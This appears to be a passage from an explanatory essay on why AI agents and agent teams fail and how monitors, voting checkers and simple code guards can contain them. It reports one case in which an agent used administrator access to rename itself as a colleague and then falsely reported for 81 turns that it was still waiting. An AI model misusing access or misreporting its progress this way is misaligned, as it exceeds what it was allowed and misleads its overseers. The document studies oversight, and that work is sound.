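Averaging *E* answers to the same question divides the variance by *E* but doesn't change the bias. In the example, averaging four answers from the model that fails at random reduces its error from 0.60 to 0.42, and averaging more can't reduce it below 0.36. The consistent model's error stays at 0.60. Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers. They warn that averaging is often impractical for agents that act in the world, since an agent usually can't undo its actions and try again.

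Their tasks all had clear targets, such as a correct answer or a set of software tests. If developers choose a bad objective, the difference between it and what they want is also a form of bias. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to make up most of the error in more capable models, because training reduces the rest. Facebook's formula always gave an angry comment 30 points, so averaging a thousand of its scores would have given the same result.

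### What critics dispute

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "incoherence", and conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that almost never fails can still get a high incoherence score, because the measure ignores how often it fails. He also thinks the results on model size are mixed at best, and that nobody can infer from them how a superintelligent system would behave.

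Members of the research team agreed in comments on the post that the word was confusing and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They revised their summary but defended the finding about length, which Hägele and colleagues now call their most robust.

The objection to the measure is good. If a model has the same chance of failing at every attempt, variance's share of its error equals its success rate. A model that fails at random 10% of the time therefore scores 90% for incoherence, compared with 40% for one that fails 60% of the time. This effect makes comparisons between large and small models hard to interpret. It can't easily explain the finding about length, because longer tasks tend to be harder, and a lower success rate would reduce variance's share.

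*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that finding. A short argument may justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make several seem plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Anyone relying on the answers would still find the mistakes less consistent on longer work, but making the model reason less might not help. The models came out in the first half of 2025, and agents now handle much longer tasks, so the size of the effect may have changed.

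### General ability from bounded services

If AI systems are hardest to check on long, open-ended work, developers could avoid giving such work to any one system. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed a plan of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). General ability would come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources and time. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, while others develop and test new services.

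This approach would replace Byrnes's imaginary AGI that founds a company with one service that suggests business plans, several that estimate costs and legal risks, and people who choose among the results. Engineers could write a fairly specific requirement for each service. They could also train a service that criticises plans separately from the one that writes them, so that the critic is not rewarded for approving a bad plan.

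But bounded services can combine into an unbounded system. If one service proposes plans, another carries them out and a third reports the results to the first, the loop can pursue a goal for years even though each service finishes its work in minutes. Someone also has to judge whether the plans are good, which was the hard part of the original task. Competition also gives companies a reason to remove people from the loop if they slow it down.

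A system of many modules may not be easier to predict than one trained system. It may be easier to guess how a network will fail from the outcome it was trained to produce and its training environment than to guess how a modular system will fail from thousands of lines of code connecting its parts.

Today's agent teams are an imperfect test of Drexler's idea because developers typically build them from one general-purpose model and give each copy a different role in its instructions. An agent told to check invoices can still do everything else the model can do, so it keeps to that job only as reliably as it follows its instructions.

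### How agent teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) observed that teams of agents often did hardly any better than single agents on popular benchmarks, and tried to find out why. According to the paper's final version, they drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of teams at work, and human experts who applied the list agreed closely with each other. They then built a dataset of more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

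The failures fall into three groups. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, counted how many records in the dataset contain at least one failure from each:

| Group | Example | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | An agent disobeys its task specification | 58% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores what another told it | 53% |
| Checking | No agent properly verifies the result | 55% |

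Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion to support its own plan for redundancy. Teams whose agents belong to different owners and hold private information can fail in further ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists several with no counterpart in the original 14, including a useful ability that the team never discovers.

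A list of failures can't show whether a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total amount of reasoning, and tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In some teams, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In others, a coordinator assigned and checked the work, the agents debated with one another, or both.

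| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to one agent's success rate, so +81% in financial analysis means a rise from 35% to 63%. Averaged over all tasks and structures, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

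Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and none of them needs the others' results until the end. In Minecraft, making a diorite wall takes three quick actions: look up the recipe, place the stone, and craft it. The teams assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third was necessary, and messages among the three used up reasoning the task needed. Modular design in any machine likewise requires parts that can do most of their work without one another.

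Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, though debating teams still helped slightly on office work. This was the study's most robust result. It suggests that better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, but developers will also attempt harder ones. Developers often use a team because they want to apply more computing to a problem. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets, so their results don't show whether the extra computing helps.

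They report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce, rather than how much more often the teams fail. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often.

A coordinator that checked the agents' work caught some mistakes, reducing the rate at which agents left out necessary context from 16–25% to 8%. But letting the agents also talk directly to one another raised coordination failures from 2% to 12%. Perrow similarly warned that extra safeguards in nuclear plants can cause new failures.

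### What gets lost between agents

He's paper explains why splitting work can lose information even when every agent behaves sensibly. Suppose an agent that receives *b* findings passes on each one with probability *C* × *b*^(−δ). The constant *C* is the chance that a single finding survives one summary, and δ measures how much worse the agent does as findings crowd its memory. One agent that reads *N* findings then uses *C* × *N*^(1−δ) of them. A pyramid with *k* tiers of agents uses

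*C*^*k* × *N*^(1−δ)

Smaller workloads don't help, because each finding has to get through several of them. The crowding penalty for passing through two groups of ten is the same as for passing through one group of a hundred. Each added tier also multiplies the total by *C*, which is at most 1.

From 600 records of research agents at work, He estimates that *C* is 0.57 and δ is 0.34. Given 100 findings, a single agent would use about 12 and a two-tier team about 7. He also estimates from Cemri's dataset that about one instruction in sixteen misdirects an agent, which reduces the team's 7 to about 6.

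The estimates are rough. They treat every search result as worth keeping, although a good researcher discards most of them, and the one-in-sixteen figure depends mostly on data from one system.

However, he does find a benefit in splitting the work. A false statement that reaches an agent with a temporary job disappears when the job ends, unless the agent passes it on, while one in the top agent's memory stays and can affect everything that follows. With two tiers, the top agent reads 10 summaries instead of 100 findings, so it has fewer chances to absorb a mistake. Aircraft engineers partition systems for a similar reason. He calculates that two or three tiers usually give the best balance.

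### Evidence that nobody acted on

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

A study of 95 failed runs by six agent teams traced each failure back to its origin. The first serious fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run, long before its effects were visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Similarly, at Three Mile Island, a high pipe temperature indicated that a relief valve was stuck open, but operators discounted it.

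*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also found 300 records in which an agent ignored a relevant result or didn't share it, but only 14 in which an agent misinterpreted one.

Claude, a language model, labelled Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, all of which had failed. Successful runs may also contain plenty of unused evidence, so the 72% doesn't prove that neglecting evidence causes failures. It does suggest that the team could have prevented many failures with information it already had.

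Some of the faults came from the software around the neural networks rather than the networks themselves. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Any competent programmer could fix that, but other faults are harder to repair. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have fixed the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the mistake was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

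Wang and colleagues think the remedies that would have addressed the most failures include fixing the task rules at the start, rechecking an agent's beliefs against the actual environment, and having an independent judge read the neglected evidence. They didn't test these remedies, and the judge is useful only if it really is independent.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of mistakes. If they miss them independently, both will miss the same mistake 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always miss the same ones, the second checker adds nothing, and 10% still get through. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

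*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each checker's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, two checkers together miss 5.5%, which is more than five times the rate that someone who assumed independence would expect.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of more than 350 models, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which Hägele and colleagues cite, likewise found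 that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them.

These measurements come from benchmark questions, and mistakes in long tasks might coincide more or less often. But they are a reason for caution about getting reliability by voting. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes this kind of voting, with tasks divided into small steps, several agents doing each step, and the answer they agree on being accepted.

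How much voting helps a team of agents depends on whether they err independently. In an invented example, an agent that gets 5% of steps wrong has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If five such agents vote on each step and err independently, the majority will be wrong on only about 0.12% of steps, so the team's chance is 89%. Now suppose all five agents fail on the same 2% of steps, but their other errors remain independent. Each agent still gets 5% of steps wrong overall, but the team's chance falls to 13%.

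Averaging one model's answers removes their variance. Using different models can also remove some of the bias, but only the part they don't share. Kim and colleagues tried 13 teams of mixed models on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams of only the stronger model, and debating teams did 2 points better, mostly because of their strongest member. So the loss in ability from adding a different model can outweigh the gain in diversity.

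Agents that start out independent may lose that independence if they talk to each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which criticism from the other agents eliminated a correct minority view. In another team, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident forecast without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Developers can prevent the first problem by collecting each agent's verdict before it sees the other agents' verdicts.

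Adding a human checker doesn't guarantee an independent check either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, their results may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The danger is greatest for work that has no clear test of success, where a plausible mistake can convince every reader.

### Simple guards around learned parts

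An engineer can avoid shared mistakes by making the checker as different as possible from the thing it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple guards, which do this. Engineers in critical industries already treat bought-in software of unknown quality similarly, surrounding it with protections instead of trusting it.

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills. A guard written in ordinary code allows only payments to approved accounts, and no more than £5,000 a day. If nobody can get around the guard, which is the kind of property the seL4 team proved for its kernel, even a confused or malicious agent can't exceed those limits.

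A guard of this kind would also have helped with the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner. Without anyone having to work out what the agent was thinking, ordinary access controls could have stopped it from changing user accounts, and a timer could have ended its 81 turns of waiting.

The payment guard can't check whether an invoice is genuine, though. That means reading the invoice and comparing it with what the company ordered, which probably requires another language model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest layers of guards. Those close to the AI component may themselves use machine learning. Each later guard is simpler and limits what happens when the one before it fails, and the last is a conventional program that engineers can fully examine. In the example, a model checks the invoices, and the daily limit caps the loss if the model accepts a fake one.

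Layers work well when a simple rule can keep the worst outcome tolerable, but many machines have no such rule. A guard on a self-driving car has to detect what is in front of the car before it can apply any rule. Detection usually depends on machine learning, so the guard may miss the same things as the driving software. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing this risk by using different sensors and models, and by dividing the car's operating domain into much narrower sets of conditions. Different sensors make layers more independent than different language models do, because radar and a camera respond to different physical properties of a pedestrian.

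A guard on a health-advice assistant would need judgment more than perception. Ordinary code can block a dose above a fixed limit, but it can't determine whether a calm, accurate answer will persuade a particular reader to ignore chest pain, and no second sensor measures this. Developers can use another language model as a check, but it was probably trained on much of the same text as the assistant and has only the same conversation to work from.
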